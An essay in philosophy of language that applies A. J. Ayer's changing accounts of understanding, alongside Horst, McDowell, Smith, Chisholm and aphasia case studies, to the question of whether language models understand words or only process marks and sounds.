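# Can a machine understand words, or only process marks and sounds? Ayer's distinction applied to machines

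## What separates hearing noises from understanding what is said?

To understand a sentence is to grasp what it means, not only how it sounds or looks. Philosophers disagree about what that involves, and now also about whether machines can do it. Language models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and they are usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They write fluent sentences on almost any subject. Some philosophers hold that such a system understands at least part of what it reads and writes, while others hold that it only processes marks and sounds, and that only the humans in the exchange understand anything.

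The British philosopher A. J. Ayer (1910–1989) asked what has to be true of a person who uses a symbol with understanding. He seems never to have contrasted understanding words with processing noises in a single passage, so any version of the contrast that covers language models is a reconstruction from his writing on meaning and thinking.

Reiland's *On Experiencing Meanings* (2015) uses the Estonian sentence "Kao minema!", which means "Get lost!". Suppose a stranger shouts it at two people, only one of whom knows Estonian. The same sound reaches both, but only the Estonian speaker hears an order to leave. Her companion hears an angry voice and can't tell how many words it said.

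But even the companion, who misses the words themselves, hears more than noise. Barry C. Smith observes in *Speech Sounds and the Direct Meeting of Minds* that people listening to a completely foreign language usually assume somebody is saying something, and they notice others reacting to it. Tone of voice also reveals a lot about a speaker's mood. In experiments Smith cites, listeners reliably recognised emotions in recordings that masked the words.

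### Sound, symbol, word

Part of the argument about machines comes from using "symbol" for different things. Steven Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, a critique of the theory that the mind is a kind of computer, distinguishes markers, counters and signifiers. A marker is anything that counts as an instance of a conventional type, such as a letter, a numeral or a speech sound. A counter is a marker insofar as it has a place in a system of rules for combining symbols, and a signifier is a marker insofar as it has a meaning. The physical mark or sound underlies all three, and is just the shape or noise, whether or not it means anything. For most purposes three plain terms are enough: the sound (or mark), the symbol that it is an instance of, and the word with its meaning.

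A sound is different from a symbol because physical form alone does not determine which symbol something is. In one of Horst's examples, an optometrist with Greek-speaking patients puts up the wrong chart, and a patient called Jones reads out "P" for a character the optometrist drew as a rho. The shape counts as a P under the conventions for Roman letters and as a rho under the Greek ones, and Horst concludes that each man is partly right.

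Someone can also recognize symbols without knowing what they mean. Horst imagines the Victorian explorer Richard Burton finding a clay tablet in an unknown script. Burton could list the characters, compare them with other African scripts and guess which sequences make up words, all before he knew what any of them meant. The letters d-o-g form the same string in London and in Paris, but the string has a meaning only in English. A string's grammar also depends on how it is used. The string "F a d" has no grammar on a line of an eyechart. As an English word it is a noun, which fits only some positions in a sentence, and in formal logic it can be a formula that applies the predicate F to a and d.

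Philosophers distinguish syntax from semantics. *Syntax* covers the properties of symbols that depend only on their form and arrangement, though Horst insists that an arrangement counts as grammar only within a shared practice of using the symbols. *Semantics* covers what symbols mean, including what they refer to and when sentences made of them are true. *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it picks out, as "Tallinn" picks out a city. *Intentionality* is the broader property of being about something, which both beliefs and sentences have.

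### What a computer's symbols are

Once these levels are distinguished, the phrase "the machine processes symbols" is ambiguous. An ordinary computer contains circuits with two stable voltage states. The pattern 00000010 stands for the number two under one engineering convention. Three patterns of this kind in a row can stand for the letters t, w and o under another convention, the ASCII code for characters, and English speakers read those letters as a word for the same number. A computer therefore does store and transform symbols in the everyday sense, and Horst accepts this. A sheet of paper also stores symbols in that sense, but a computer's circuits turn one pattern into another, in ways that engineers have arranged to match the rules of arithmetic or of some other human practice. The circuits respond to voltages, and the conventions people use to read those voltages don't affect what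 the circuits do next.

Horst finds a separate, technical sense of "symbol" in the work of the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who use the word for a physical pattern that plays a certain causal part in a machine's workings. Horst calls such a pattern a machine-counter. It does not depend on any convention. A soda machine, for example, has internal states of this kind, and nobody reads them. So a person who says that a machine processes symbols may mean that it transforms patterns which people read as symbols, or that its own states play certain parts in its workings. Neither claim means that the machine understands a word, and Horst complains that writers move from one claim to another without noticing.

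A language model cuts text into tokens, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and uses the vectors to predict the next token. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, so it is a symbol in the everyday sense. The vectors are closer to machine-counters, since what matters about them is their role in the computation. Horst was writing about machines whose programmers set the rules, whereas a language model learns its rules from an enormous record of people using words. Human conventions therefore do shape what its circuits do, though indirectly. This leaves open whether the model is any nearer to the level of words.

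Producing good English does not show that a machine understands it, either. Horst distinguishes what a symbol can mean under the conventions of a language from what its author intended by it and what a reader takes it to mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. Horst's distinctions, however, allow that a sentence on a screen has a conventional meaning for any English reader, whether or not anybody meant something by it. Even that would not show that the machine understands the sentence, since a phrasebook also contains meaningful sentences without understanding them.

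### What the competent listener has in addition

On one way of counting, all that reaches the Estonian speaker from outside is sound. The American philosopher W. V. Quine built his account of meaning on that thought. He argued that people learn a language by observing what others say and do, so the only evidence for what anybody means is behaviour in observable circumstances. Decock (2010), in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics*, quotes his remark that a psychologist may or may not be a behaviourist but that "in linguistics one has no choice". *Behaviourism* here is the view that to understand is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. Quine's own argument was about evidence, and he replaced ordinary meaning with "stimulus meaning", which is determined by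 whether the speaker assents to or dissents from a sentence in observable circumstances.

Smith objects that Quine's account leaves out far too much, because listeners hear something much more definite than a pattern of assent. Quine could answer that words can seem to have a definite meaning without having one. He accepted, after all, that his approach left translation between languages indeterminate, and denied that this counted against it.

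An obvious alternative is that the meaning is in the speaker's mind and the listener has to guess it from the sounds. John McDowell, whom Smith discusses at length, rejects both views. He argues that both assume a speaker presents nothing to the world except sounds and movements that one could describe without mentioning meaning. For McDowell, the meaning is in the words, "open to view" for anyone who has learned the language. Somebody who knows Estonian does not first hear a noise and then work out what it signifies. This describes the experience of listening well, but it explains much less about how learning a language lets people hear meaning in it. McDowell himself asks how drilling people in a way of behaving could make them directly aware of facts that they could not perceive before.

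Jerry Fodor drew a different conclusion from the same experience. People cannot hear a sentence of their own language as mere noise even if they want to, and Fodor took this as a sign of an automatic mechanism. He proposed that perception and language depend on modules, specialised systems whose features, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, include mandatory operation. The language module unconsciously analyses an utterance into speech sounds, words and grammatical structure, then passes the result to conscious thought. Smith cites support from the psychologists William Marslen-Wilson and Lorraine Tyler, who observed that people who try to attend only to the acoustic properties of speech seem unable to avoid identifying the words. The proposal is part of a larger theory that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*,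 treats thinking as computation over inner representations that, like sentences, have a syntax and a semantics.

McDowell and Fodor both appeal to how immediate understanding feels, so that feeling doesn't favor either view. The physical facts about speech are more useful. The sound stream has no gaps between words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Perception*, the d in "di" and the d in "du" correspond to very different acoustic patterns, while the p of "pi" and the k of "ka" have nearly the same one. When experimenters replace a speech sound in the middle of a word with a cough, listeners report hearing the whole word with a cough in the background. A person who hears "ba" while watching lips that form "ga" hears "da". Smith also describes work by Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues (2005) with computer-generated tones that resemble speech. Listeners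 first hear the tones as electronic glides, then suddenly as syllables, and different brain areas become active even though the tones have not changed.

So much of what the Estonian speaker hears, including the breaks between words, is not in the sound. Grammar raises a further problem for McDowell. Mary is the one who gets fed in "I know Mary expected to feed herself", but not in "I wonder who Mary expected to feed herself", although the last five words are the same. Smith concludes that listeners read linguistic structure into speech. Strictly, he says, people hear a voice and supply the meanings themselves. If a shop assistant in Glasgow asks "Would you like a wee poke?", she is offering a paper bag, but only a customer who has attached that meaning to "poke" will hear the offer. Children learn to give sounds meanings while they and an adult attend to the same thing, and conversation succeeds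 when speaker and hearer have attached the same meanings to the same words. Smith compares speaking to tapping out a tune. The person tapping hears the melody, and a listener who knows it may hear it too, but anyone else hears only taps.

The strongest evidence shows that the listener's brain contributes speech sounds, word boundaries and grammatical structure, but this evidence bears least on the dispute over where word meanings are. Smith agrees with McDowell that people do not assemble the meanings of words from meaningless parts in this way, so the acoustics cannot settle the matter. A follower of McDowell could accept that the brain supplies the sounds and the grammar and still treat word meaning as public. Smith doubts that anyone could make this mixed view work, but he does not refute it. His own account also has a gap. If understanding a word is hearing it with a meaning one has attached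 to it, we still need an explanation of what attaching a meaning is and how it differs from associating one noise with others. Whether a machine that learns from text can understand words depends almost entirely on that explanation.

Smith's one observation about machines is that people hear meaning in synthesised speech in the usual way, and call a satellite navigation voice insistent or cold, although no person is speaking. A listener's sense that someone is addressing her is therefore poor evidence about what is producing the speech.

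### Do listeners hear meanings?

The disagreement between McDowell and Smith closely resembles one in the philosophy of perception about whether people hear meanings at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auditory Perception* distinguishes a conservative view, on which people hear only sounds and grasp their meaning by thinking, from a liberal view, on which people hear the sounds as meaningful. A moderately liberal view, between the two, holds that learning a language changes what people hear, but that the change is limited to the language's speech sounds and does not extend to meanings.

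*Against Hearing Meanings* (O'Callaghan, 2011) defends the moderate view with an argument from homophones, words that sound alike but differ in meaning. If people heard meanings, hearing each one should be distinctive in some way. *In defense of hearing meanings* (Brogaard, 2016) sets out O'Callaghan's test sentences, in which Ernest uses a pole to vault over a bar, Mac visits the southern pole of the Earth, and Bubb gets the most votes in a poll. O'Callaghan maintains that however closely one listens, nothing audible distinguishes the three utterances of "pole" or "poll". The listener still knows which is which. He thinks learning Estonian changes a student's hearing only by attuning it to the sounds that matter in Estonian.

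Brogaard denies that the three experiences are alike. She says that pronouncing a word in isolation is not yet using it, and that in a sentence its meaning does affect what hearing it is like. She adds the Danish sentence "Giv dukken til Poll" ("Give the doll to Poll"), in which the familiar sound would leave an English listener with no impression of meaning. However, that example compares a meaning with no meaning, while O'Callaghan's challenge was to find an audible difference between two meanings. On that point, her report of experience conflicts with O'Callaghan's. It is harder to answer her remark that a written message in a known language also looks different from one in an unknown language, because better hearing of speech sounds cannot explain that difference.

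Reiland agrees with O'Callaghan that people do not hear meanings, but thinks he has explained only part of the contrast. Many opera singers know the sounds of Italian well but do not understand it. If one of them then learned the language, her experience of listening to Italian would change again, with no new speech sounds to account for the change. Reiland attributes this change to her use of her knowledge of what the words mean, which either has a feel of its own or brings sensory accompaniments with it. In his account, a listener hears sounds, recognises them as particular words and sentences, applies her knowledge of their meaning, and then works out from the situation what the speaker was doing with them. This already accounts for comprehension, so adding that the meaning also alters the sound explains nothing further.

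Context poses a difficulty for the view that understanding is a kind of perception. After "The policeman arrested the robber", people take "He was wearing a mask" to be about the robber. Jason Stanley, quoted by Brogaard, argues that they infer this from what they know about the world. Brogaard replies that background knowledge can shape perception without any inference, and Gasparri and Murez (2019) renew the objection against her in *Hearing Meanings*. On either view, people use some knowledge of robbers to understand the second sentence.

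### Three accounts of understanding

The Estonian speaker has something her companion lacks, and if the homophone argument works, it is not another quality of the sound. There are three main candidates for what it is.

The difference may be an experience. It feels a certain way to hear "Kao minema!" as an order to leave, and on this account understanding is that conscious grasp of the meaning. Reiland suggests that using one's knowledge of meaning has its own feel. If so, the experience need not be auditory, although he thinks the feel accompanies understanding and doesn't define understanding by it.

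The difference may instead be an ability. The Estonian speaker can walk off, take offence, translate the sentence or explain what would count as obeying it, and she has this ability even if she stands still and says nothing. Behaviourism is the most pared-down version of this idea.

Understanding may instead be an internal state with the right causal role. *Functionalism* is the view that mental states are defined by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever they are made of. On this view, understanding the shout would mean having a state that the sentence causes, that combines with a belief about whom the stranger is addressing, and that leads the hearer to leave or argue. Fodor's inner representations are one proposal about what such states are like.

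In an ordinary speaker of Estonian, the experience, the ability and the internal state occur together, so people have no reason in everyday life to choose which of them is understanding. With machines we have to choose, and most of the further questions about whether they understand depend on which account is right. If understanding is an experience, correct answers alone could not show that a language model has it, however many it gave. If it is an ability, correct answers are the relevant evidence, provided the model also gives them in enough cases that nobody prepared it for. If it is an internal state, two systems could give exactly the same answers while only one of them understood, and an investigator would have to look at how each arrived at them.

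## What did Ayer think it takes to use a symbol with understanding?

Ayer first held a version of the ability account, but became less and less satisfied with it. In 1936 he defined understanding in terms of what people do. In 1947 he added that words must connect with the world, and by 1963 he thought that someone could have every reason to trust behaviour and still be misled by it. When he compared people with machines in 1936 and 1963, he was asking whether the machines were conscious, so we have to reconstruct any view he had on whether they understood.

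### 1936: understanding as harmony of behaviour

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Ayer was 24 when he wrote *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), which made him the leading English representative of logical positivism. Logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna, held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could count for or against it. Ayer also held that all such statements are ultimately about "sense-contents", the momentary items a person is aware of when seeing, hearing or feeling.

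This makes other people's minds a problem, since nobody can have another person's sensations. Many philosophers had argued by analogy that because other bodies behave as mine does, they probably have minds as I do. Ayer rejects this argument in *The Self and the Common World*, the book's seventh chapter. He argues that an analogy can make the existence of something I have never observed probable only if I could conceivably observe it. If no observation could reveal other people's experiences, then claims about them are meaningless, and no argument can make those claims probable. He concludes that he must define other people by the behaviour of their bodies, which he can observe.

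Ayer denies that this turns everyone else into a robot. He accepts that a conscious man differs from an unconscious machine, but he describes the difference as "a distinction between different types of perceptible behaviour". His only ground for calling an apparently conscious thing a dummy or a machine would be that it fails some test for consciousness. The standard is demanding because the thing must respond as a conscious being would to "any conceivable test", including tests that nobody ever carries out. A fluent conversation, such as Alan Turing later proposed as a test for machines, would cover only a small part of this range of tests.

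At the end of the chapter, Ayer writes that each of us has good reason to think that other people understand him, because his utterances affect their actions in the way he regards as appropriate, and theirs affect his actions in the way they regard as appropriate. He then defines mutual understanding as this "harmony of behaviour". Suppose a cook asks her assistant for the salt, gets the sugar, says "No, the other one" and gets the salt. If their exchanges generally go like this, and each takes the other's responses to be the right ones, Ayer's definition makes this harmony what their mutual understanding consists in, rather than only evidence of it.

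Ayer considers the objection that two people might agree in everything they say about colours while having entirely different sensations, and that neither could detect the difference if it were systematic. He answers that we define the content of another person's sensations by what we can observe, such as how that person sorts coloured surfaces. A colour-blind person is one who sorts some of them differently from most people. Ayer thinks he could not even talk about a difference that could never show itself. Applied to language, this argument leaves no room for a hidden difference between a person who understands "red" and one who merely uses it correctly in every possible situation.

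The word "regards" is a weak spot in the definition, because regarding a response as appropriate seems already to involve understanding what one asked for. Ayer could say that in other people this, too, comes down to behaviour, such as repeating a request or accepting the salt. But he did not treat his own mind this way. In *Alfred Jules Ayer*, a memoir for the British Academy, Quinton (1997) points out the resulting asymmetry, in which "I am in pain" reports an experience while "you are in pain" is a conjecture about behaviour. My statement that I am in pain would then be compatible with your statement that I am not, which Quinton calls absurd. In the preface to the 1946 second edition, Ayer tentatively brought back the argument from analogy.

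The last chapter of the 1936 book also contains a rule about symbols. People may use a symbol if someone could, in principle, translate the sentences containing it into sentences about sense-contents, that is, explain how observation could support them. "Atom" and "table" both meet this condition, although neither has a word-for-word definition in terms of sense-contents. But the condition applies to the symbol, not to the person using it. A man who repeats "electrons have negative charge" without any idea what would count for or against it is still using a word that meets the condition. So Ayer had one account of when words have meaning and another of when people understand each other, and he still needed to explain what makes a particular speaker's use of a word meaningful.

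### 1947: thinking as the use of symbols

Ayer (1947) took up this question in *Thinking and Meaning*, his inaugural lecture as a professor in London. As Quinton describes it, the lecture starts from a theory of thinking with five parts: a person who thinks, the mind he thinks with, mental acts such as believing or doubting, the words and images in which he thinks, and the object of his thought, which is its meaning. Ayer then eliminates as many of these parts as he can.

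Ayer rejects the idea that people think with the mind. He argues that people see with their eyes but do not think with anything, and that "the mind" is only a name for a class of mental events. He also rejects separate acts of thinking, because introspection does not reveal them. In his view, thinking is the use of symbols, so far as the person uses them intelligently or meaningfully, rather than something that accompanies their use.

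Ayer thought that meaning words differs from merely producing them because of the speaker's dispositions, not because an inner process runs alongside the words. On his view, to do something intelligently is to be ready to correct or adjust it while doing it, rather than carrying on mechanically. For example, two people might read aloud from a recipe in which a misprint calls for two cups of salt. One knows English, and the other has only learned to pronounce it. They may sound exactly alike, even at the misprint, because the English speaker might carry on out of politeness. But she could have stopped, suggested teaspoons, put the instruction in other words or fetched the salt. These tendencies make her reading a meaningful use of the words, even when she doesn't exercise them. Gilbert Ryle, Ayer's former tutor, developed the same idea at length in *The Concept of Mind*, and Ayer dedicated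 the lecture to him.

Ayer thought that abstract "objects of thought", such as concepts and propositions, explain nothing about understanding. According to Quinton, Ayer regarded "concept" and "proposition" as dummies, synonyms for the very thing they are meant to explain. Suppose we say that the English speaker, unlike the other reader, grasps the concept of salt or the proposition that the sentence expresses. We then have to say what grasping the concept involves. The obvious answer is being able to use "salt", or another word for it, with the right meaning, but that ability is what we were trying to explain. This doesn't prove that there are no concepts or propositions, only that adding them doesn't explain the difference between the two readers.

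Ayer proposed that to give the meaning of a symbol is to interpret it by means of other symbols, but he saw that descriptive symbols must also, in the end, be related to "actual situations". A person who knew no Estonian and had only an Estonian dictionary written in Estonian could look up word after word and never find out what any of them was about. Relating symbols to situations let Ayer connect language to the world without a separate realm of meanings.

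English speakers' practice connects "salt" with salt no matter who utters the word, so even the reader who can only pronounce English utters a symbol that is related to actual situations. If the requirement is to separate this reader from the one who understands English, the user must be able to make the connection herself, for example by recognising salt or by doing the right thing when someone asks for it. The difference between using a word that other people connect with things and making that connection oneself hardly matters for ordinary speakers, who can usually do both, but it matters a great deal for machines.

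The lecture attracted more attention than inaugural lectures usually do. H. H. Price, whose teaching at Oxford had influenced Ayer, discussed it in an article in the journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, and J. D. Mabbott also wrote an article about it. Quinton brings up pondering, or working something out in one's head, which Ryle admitted did not fit his approach very well. A person who is pondering may do nothing that others can observe. Quinton thinks this was no problem for Ayer, who had no objection to private events and could count silent words and images as symbols in use.

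A more serious objection, from Hartnack's *Professor Ayer's Honest Ghost*, is that saying something meaningfully presupposes a thought and so cannot be identical with it. Hartnack was replying to a later paper of Ayer's about Ryle. By then, Hartnack reports, Ayer rejected the claim that all talk about the mind can be translated into talk about behaviour, though he thought a weaker thesis might hold for thoughts that people express openly. Hartnack answers that speakers already know what they are going to say and do not learn it by listening to themselves. Knowing that today is Thursday the 14th, he concludes that next Tuesday is the 19th by adding seven and subtracting two. This makes sense only because he knows that a week has seven days and that Tuesday comes two days before Thursday, but he need not think of either fact while calculating. Similarly, a surgeon applies a great deal of medical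 theory while she operates without reciting any of it.

Ayer could accept most of this. Hartnack agrees that knowing such things includes being able to state them on request and use them to justify other statements, and these are the kind of dispositions Ayer had in mind. But Hartnack also argues that beliefs and statements cannot be dispositions, because they are true or false and rest on better or worse evidence, whereas a tendency to fetch salt is not true or false. Even a full description of what a person tends to do does not seem enough to tell us what she believes, and so what would make her belief true.

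### Chisholm's case against behavioural theories of signs

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm had already examined that step in detail in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952). He begins from Franz Brentano's claim that only mental phenomena have intentionality. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there are none, but he cannot sit in a tub unless there is a tub. Chisholm turns this into a test for sentences. A simple statement is intentional if it contains a noun phrase but does not imply either that something fits the phrase or that nothing does. "Parsifal sought the Holy Grail" is intentional because it does not imply whether the Grail exists. A psychologist might try to avoid intentional sentences by writing that a dog has an "F-expectancy", but she can probably explain the term only by saying that the dog expects food.

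Some statements about dispositions are also intentional by this test, but Chisholm thinks they are easy to rephrase. "The roof is vulnerable to future hurricanes" becomes "If there should be future hurricanes, the roof would be damaged." He asks whether we can rephrase statements about interpreting signs in the same way, and tries two theories.

On the substitute-stimulus theory, a sign affects an organism much as the thing it signifies would. A bell is a sign of food to a dog because the dog responds to the bell roughly as it would to food. It is hard to say how similar the effects must be. If sharing some effects is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since they all cause some activity in the nerves. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog tries to eat it. If the sign must have effects that only food can have, only food can be a sign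 of food.

The preparatory-stimulus theory does better. It treats a sign as something that prepares the organism for what the sign signifies. The bell puts the dog into a bodily state in which it will be surprised if no food comes and will have what Bertrand Russell called a "yes-feeling" if food does come. Chisholm concedes that this may work for the dog. If physiologists could describe the state independently, interpreting at least some signs would involve no intentionality.

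He does not think the theory works for people. Jones hears some words and takes them as a sign that his aunt is waiting at the railroad station. On the theory, the words dispose him to have a yes-feeling if she is there and to be surprised if she isn't. But Jones may stay away from the station, so we must add "if he goes there". He may go briefly and not care whether she is there, so we must add "if he looks for her", and "looks for" is an intentional term. He may meet her and mistake her for somebody else, so he must also perceive that she is his aunt. Or he may go to the bus terminal, thinking it is the railroad station, so we must add something about his beliefs. Each repair brings back the kind of term the theory was supposed to eliminate.

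Chisholm's argument applies to Ayer, although Chisholm was not writing about him. The woman who changes "cups" to "teaspoons" is correcting the recipe only if she takes it to be about salt and wants the dish to be edible. If she believed it was a recipe for modelling dough, the same disposition to avoid mistakes would lead her to leave "cups" unchanged. The harmony in Ayer's 1936 account also depends on what each person regards as appropriate. Both accounts need beliefs and wants that are themselves about things to explain what understanding a sentence is.

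Still, the argument falls short of a proof, since Chisholm claims only that we should presume Brentano is right until somebody produces the missing analysis. Chisholm tries to eliminate intentional terms from the account of a single sign, but a functionalist could try to define belief, desire and perception together, through their causal relations to each other and to behaviour. The example of Jones and his aunt also doesn't depend on what Jones is made of. If the argument is right, a machine would need something like beliefs and aims, as well as good responses, to understand English, but it might have them.

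Chisholm treats "The expression 'the Holy Grail' refers to such-and-such a goblet" as short for the statement that English speakers use the expression to refer to that goblet. On this view, words refer because people use them to refer, so an expression on a computer screen could refer to something even if nothing inside the computer did.

### Two later attempts

Ayer returned to these questions in "What is Communication?", an essay in *Studies in communication* (1955), the first book from a new research centre at University College London. Michael Oakeshott's *Spectator* review, *Communicado* (1956), describes the essay as dealing with how words are related to "the experiences they are supposed to encode" and to what they signify. Two people can use a word for the same thing but connect it with different experiences. For example, salt may taste different to you and to me, though we both use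 "salt" for the same white crystals. In 1936 Ayer had barely separated the two relations, because he defined material things through sense-contents and the content of other people's experiences through their observable reactions.

Three years later he gave a paper called *Meaning and Intentionality* (1958) to an international congress of philosophy. It drew at least three published replies, but Quinton says that it came to no very definite conclusion. In another paper, *Phenomenology and linguistic analysis II*, included in a 1976 anthology, Ayer admits that he is not entirely clear what the doctrine of intentionality means, and explains it by the views it rules out. One of these is that "assenting to a given form of words", together with tendencies to act, could amount to believing something. Ayer does not endorse the doctrine here, but the view it rules out is very close to the one he had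 defended in 1947.

Quinton suggests that Ayer was dissatisfied with the 1947 lecture, which would explain why he never reprinted it. Ayer continued to have trouble with the part about "actual situations". Hilary Putnam criticised his account of reference in an essay for a volume on Ayer's philosophy, and recalls Ayer's reply in *Logical Positivism and Intentionality* (1991). Ayer said that he could not answer the objections satisfactorily, and that it was only a small consolation that, in his opinion, nobody else could account for reference either.

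### 1963: the child among the automata

By the time he wrote *The Concept of a Person* (1963), Ayer had given up the idea that statements about another person's experiences are statements about behaviour. He repeats C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards's joke that one can apply this idea to oneself only by feigning anaesthesia. He had also relaxed his principle about meaning, so that a statement could make sense if people could test it indirectly. In the essay he argues against P. F. Strawson, who held that behaviour is a "logically adequate" criterion for saying that others are conscious. Strawson also held that nobody could ascribe experiences to himself without being prepared to ascribe them to others. If both claims were right, we would not need an argument from analogy.

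Ayer cannot see what "logically adequate" means. If behaviour entailed pain, a statement about pain would be a statement about behaviour, and if behaviour were only good evidence of pain, we would again be relying on analogy. Strawson had compared behaviour to the markings on a playing card, which are an adequate criterion for calling it the Queen of Hearts, although the name also gives it powers in the game. Ayer replies that the conventions of the game connect a card's look with its role, but no convention connects a grimace with pain. A man can grimace exactly as people in pain do, and we can still say without contradiction that he feels nothing.

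The nursery example is meant to show that someone could talk correctly about his own experiences while always being wrong about everybody else's. A child grows up without any human contact. Machines feed him, and he shares his nursery with automata, some roughly human in shape. They cry out or strike back when he hits them, and they nod or shake their heads at his questions. They can also utter simple sentences, which sights or sounds may trigger.

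A voice from a loudspeaker teaches the child to speak. To remove any human element, Ayer allows that a machine may produce the sounds, perhaps from written messages. The voice names the things in the room and gives the child sentences to imitate. It teaches him his own name, pronouns, and words for his inner states, so that he learns to say when he is hungry, happy or in pain, and to distinguish what he sees from what he imagines or remembers. It always speaks of the automata as if they were conscious too. The child finds that this fits what he observes, since the automata behave differently from the furniture.

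So the child comes to apply the concept of a person to himself and to his companions. He is right about himself but always wrong about them. Ayer concludes that the criteria Strawson calls adequate may show only that a form of words is "the proper thing to say" in the circumstances. It does not follow that what the child says is true.

Ayer sees no warrant for saying that the child has learned a different concept, one under which the automata are persons. The child applies the concept to himself because of his experiences and to others because of their behaviour, just as we do. His only bad luck is to be surrounded by automata. If he were philosophically inclined, he might notice something stereotyped in their behaviour and begin to doubt that they are conscious. That doubt would be justified, so it could hardly be senseless.

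Ayer is less sure what the doubt amounts to. Nothing inside the nursery could settle it. If the child got out and met human beings, he could compare them with the automata, and if he found out how the automata worked, he would have another reason for putting them in a different category from himself. But he would still be arguing by analogy, and could go on wondering whether the analogy was strong enough. Ayer says he doesn't know what significance a doubt has if nothing could ever allay it. He hopes for a middle way, and thinks one may be suggested by William Alston's idea that outward signs can mislead in any particular case but not in all cases, or even in most. But Ayer doesn't see what the contradiction would be if they always did.

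### Can the argument cover understanding?

The passage is about consciousness, and Ayer never asks whether the automata understand the sentences they utter. When he writes in the essay that "there is a distinction to be drawn between the sign and what it signifies", he means grimaces and other behaviour as signs of a person's inner state. He assumes that the child understands what he has learned, even though a machine taught him. It seems, then, that a loudspeaker can teach a language to someone who can see chairs and feel hunger. This does not show that language could exist without people, since somebody presumably wrote the messages and built the automata.

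Ayer's argument depends on there being no contradiction in supposing the behaviour without the experience, and this is much less clear for understanding than for pain. Applied to understanding, the argument would be that the voice could have taught the child to say "It understood me" whenever an automaton nodded at the right moment, and that this might be false even though it was the proper thing to say in the nursery. But a person who sincerely feels that she understands "salt", yet cannot recognise it, define it or do anything sensible when people mention it, is mistaken. Nobody can be wrong in that way about being in pain. "Understand" looks like another exception to the argument, since Ayer himself exempts words that already associate an experience with some pattern of behaviour, such as words for emotions and perhaps for intentions.

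So the argument applies to understanding only in part. If understanding is an experience, or includes one, the argument applies fully. If understanding is an ability, "It understood me" can still be the proper thing to say and yet be false, but for a more ordinary reason. The automata respond only "in certain limited ways", so a child who has seen them nod at a dozen questions may credit them with an ability they lack. He could discover this mistake by asking more questions, but that would not settle a doubt about what, if anything, it feels like to be an automaton.

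### One machine, three verdicts

Suppose a family has a talking machine in the kitchen. It runs on a language model trained on text, and it has a microphone and a loudspeaker but no camera, arms or sense of taste. It explains recipes, corrects itself when it says "cups" instead of "teaspoons", and objects when someone misunderstands its advice. The family acts on what it says, and dinner turns out well.

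On the 1936 definition, the machine and the family understand each other, at least about cooking. Their utterances have the effects on it that they regard as appropriate, and its objections and corrections are all the evidence Ayer could ask for that it regards their responses in the same way. The machine is probably not conscious by the standards of the same chapter, since it could not take many conceivable tests of consciousness, such as having its finger burnt. Ayer was thinking of conscious beings when he defined mutual understanding, and he might have wanted to add consciousness as a condition, but his definition mentions only the harmony of behaviour that the machine already shows.

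The machine does less well on the 1947 view. Its readiness to correct itself is the kind of disposition Ayer associated with meaningful use, but "salt" is a descriptive word, so the machine must also relate it to actual situations. If it is enough that English speakers have connected the word with salt, the machine meets this requirement, but so does the reader who can only pronounce English. The requirement excludes that reader only if users must make the connection themselves, and in that case the machine does not yet understand "salt". It might still understand "therefore", because Ayer required the connection only for descriptive symbols. It might also come to understand "salt" if it had a camera and an arm and practised finding salt.

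Ayer's 1963 argument leaves the question open. The youngest child, who has grown up with the machine, says that it understands her. That is the proper thing to say in that kitchen, but it may not be true. If understanding is an ability, she can learn more by asking the machine about things nobody in the family has ever mentioned to it. If understanding also takes experience, its answers will not settle whether it understands her. Even learning how the machine works might give her a better reason for doubt without any way to resolve it, as happened to the child in Ayer's nursery.

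## Can people process words without understanding them?

Some people are much better at handling words than at understanding them, like the reader who can pronounce a recipe without understanding it. This can result from brain damage, unusual development or an exceptional memory. Other people understand speech but can't show it by anything they say or do. Both kinds of case help us judge which evidence of understanding deserves the most weight.

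### Repeating and completing speech

In 1968 the neurologists Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described a woman with severe brain damage from carbon monoxide. Whitaker summarises the case in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization*. Most of her cortex, the brain's outer layer, had degenerated on both sides, but the classical speech areas and the fibres connecting them had survived. She didn't start conversations, answer questions or give any sign of understanding what people told her. Yet her pronunciation was normal, and she could greet people, repeat what they said, and finish a song or proverb after hearing the first line. She also learned new songs from the radio.

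When somebody said to her "Ask me no questions", she replied "I'll tell you no lies", the second half of a familiar saying. She completed other sayings in the same way, though anyone who heard only this exchange might have thought she was joking. According to Whitaker, such completions are fairly common in aphasia, the loss or impairment of language through brain damage, but he leaves open how they come about.

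Observers judged that she did not understand words because of what she failed to do with them. She could hear speech well enough to repeat it and could speak clearly, so neither deafness nor trouble articulating explains why she never answered a question. Her failure to answer is better evidence of lost comprehension than it would be in a patient who could not speak. It is still not conclusive, since such widespread damage might also have destroyed her ability to initiate any action. Whitaker says only that she had evidently lost comprehension "in the usual sense".

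The case fits Ayer's 1947 view quite well. The woman produced the same words as other people, but showed no tendency to explain, correct or act on them. Her new songs also show, as the recipe example does not, that a person can learn new sequences of words by hearing them and still give no sign of knowing what they mean.

Her condition was an extreme form of a known pattern. *Language and language disorders* defines transcortical sensory aphasia as poor comprehension with relatively intact repetition, typically after damage near Wernicke's area. A patient might repeat "Close the window" accurately without understanding it. In the mixed form, also called isolation of the speech area, patients also say little of their own accord. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes a 58-year-old man who suddenly became unable to communicate but echoed other people's speech. Transcortical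 aphasias of all types make up 4–20% of aphasias, according to *Thinking on Treating Echolalia in Aphasia*.

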